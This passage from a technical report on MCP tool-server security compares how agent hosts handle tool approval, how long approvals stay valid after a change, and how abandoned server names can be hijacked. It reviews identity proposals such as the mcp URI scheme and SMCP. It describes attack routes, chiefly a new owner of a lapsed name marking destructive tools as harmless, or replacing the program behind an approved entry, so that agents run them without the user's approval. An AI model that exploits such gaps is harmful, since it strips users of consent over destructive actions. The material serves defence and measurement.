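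Across 25 open-source applications, the share of cases in which a destructive tool could run without approval would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. But users would get many more unnecessary questions. For tools that an automated scan had flagged but reviewers judged not destructive, the share of cases with a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. These shares count combinations of a tool and an application, so they don't show how many questions a typical user would see in a day.

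Yao and colleagues assumed that servers were honest. After a takeover, the name's new owner writes the labels and could mark a destructive tool as harmless so that the user is not asked to approve it. An approval rule meant to prevent an agent's mistakes can therefore fail against a hostile server.

### What hosts checked in late 2026

Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products in September 2026 to see what happened when an approved tool began to accept more inputs. They ran four, read the source code of one, and relied on documentation for the other three.

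| Product | What happened after the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | The old approval remained valid | Source code |
| Claude Code | Approval rules matched the tool's name | Documentation |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Could not be determined | Documentation |
| Official MCP software kits for TypeScript and Python | The new definition took effect without a warning | Tests and source code |
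| Vercel AI SDK | No warning by default, with an optional check for any change | Tests and source code |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | No warning, because it compared only descriptions | Tests and source code |

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked for new approval. The Vercel AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, came closest, with a check that developers have to switch on.

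Advice about these products goes out of date quickly. *MCP-DPT*, a survey of defences published in April 2026, says that mcp-scan can pin trusted tools. But according to Ameur and colleagues, mcp-scan's developers removed its check for changed descriptions in version 0.4.6.

Many hosts have no approval to renew. Yao and colleagues found no approval step in the default settings of 32 of 41 open-source hosts and software kits, including Goose, LibreChat and Open WebUI. VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed and Crush were among the seven that normally asked before running an MCP tool.

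Some hosts have also kept approvals in force after the approved content changed. According to Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*, the security company Check Point found in 2025 that Cursor tied approval to the name of a server's entry in the settings and ignored the entry's contents. An attacker could therefore replace the program behind an approved name without triggering a new approval request. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 that July. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI similarly continued to trust a project after its settings had changed.

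Even a check of the settings would not protect Ben, because his entry is the same before and after the takeover.

### Finding abandoned names in one's own settings

Users can look for abandoned names before a stranger finds them. They list every outside account, package and domain that their tools use, then check whether each one still has an owner. If one doesn't, they need to replace the reference with a new address or a private copy, or remove it. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to search default settings, comments and documentation as well as working code.

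The scan has to look up the account as well as test the link, because a link like Ben's may never stop working. GitHub had no account called old-name from 4 May until 20 July, so a monthly scan for the account would have given Ben at least two chances to switch to the new address.

How often to scan depends on the service. A monthly scan should find a deleted GitHub account within the 90-day waiting period. After a rename, a stranger could take the old name before even a daily scan runs, and an ordinary scan would then find nothing wrong.

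### Proposals for finding and identifying servers

Several proposals would give agents a standard way to find MCP servers or confirm their identity. For abandoned names, the important difference is whether a proposal ties identity to current control of a domain or to something a new owner of the domain doesn't receive.

*The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism* (Serra, 2026) proposes letting an agent find a server from a domain alone. Given mcp://example.com, the host would download a small file from a fixed location on example.com. The file would contain the server's address, which would have to be on the same domain or one of its subdomains. The domain's owner could also sign the file and publish the public key in the domain's DNS records.

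If the domain lapses, its next owner can publish a new file and a new key, and all the checks will pass. The proposal also requires hosts to download the file again once it expires, usually within 90 days. That is sensible while the owner stays the same, but after a takeover, hosts pick up the new owner's version sooner. The security section covers forged files and DNS tampering, but not a change of owner.

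Serra submitted the proposal as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The March 2026 version was due to expire on 25 September and had not been adopted as a standard. A host could make the scheme safer by saving the first key it receives for each domain, though the draft doesn't require this.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central registry that would give each server a permanent 32-character code and a digital credential linked to a key. At the start of each session, the server would have to prove that it holds the key. A stranger who bought the lapsed domain of Dev's server would not have the key, so the connection would fail.

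In a planned change of operator, the registry would update the server's record and could issue new credentials, while the code would apparently stay the same. This lets an honest successor take over without disrupting users, but a host that had recorded only the code would not detect the new operator. The registry could also lock or revoke an identity after misuse or a leaked key. If an author stopped responding, somebody would have to tell the registry and decide who, if anyone, should receive the identity. Hou and colleagues support their design with worked examples but do not measure how well it prevents attacks.

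*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a host verifies a server's clearance before admitting it and limits which of the server's tools the agent may call. The system could not yet revoke a single clearance or check that it was recent, so a clearance issued before an owner left could remain valid afterwards. Whether a stranger could use it would depend on whether it identified the server by its address or by a key.

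The same distinction applies to agent name services, which are directories that translate an agent's name into an address. If a service grants names to whoever controls a matching domain, a stranger who registers a lapsed domain can take over the agent's identity. If it ties names to keys, the stranger also needs the key, but the service then needs a recovery procedure for owners who lose theirs. A careless procedure, such as one that sends a message to an email address at the lapsed domain, would let the stranger take over the name without the original key.
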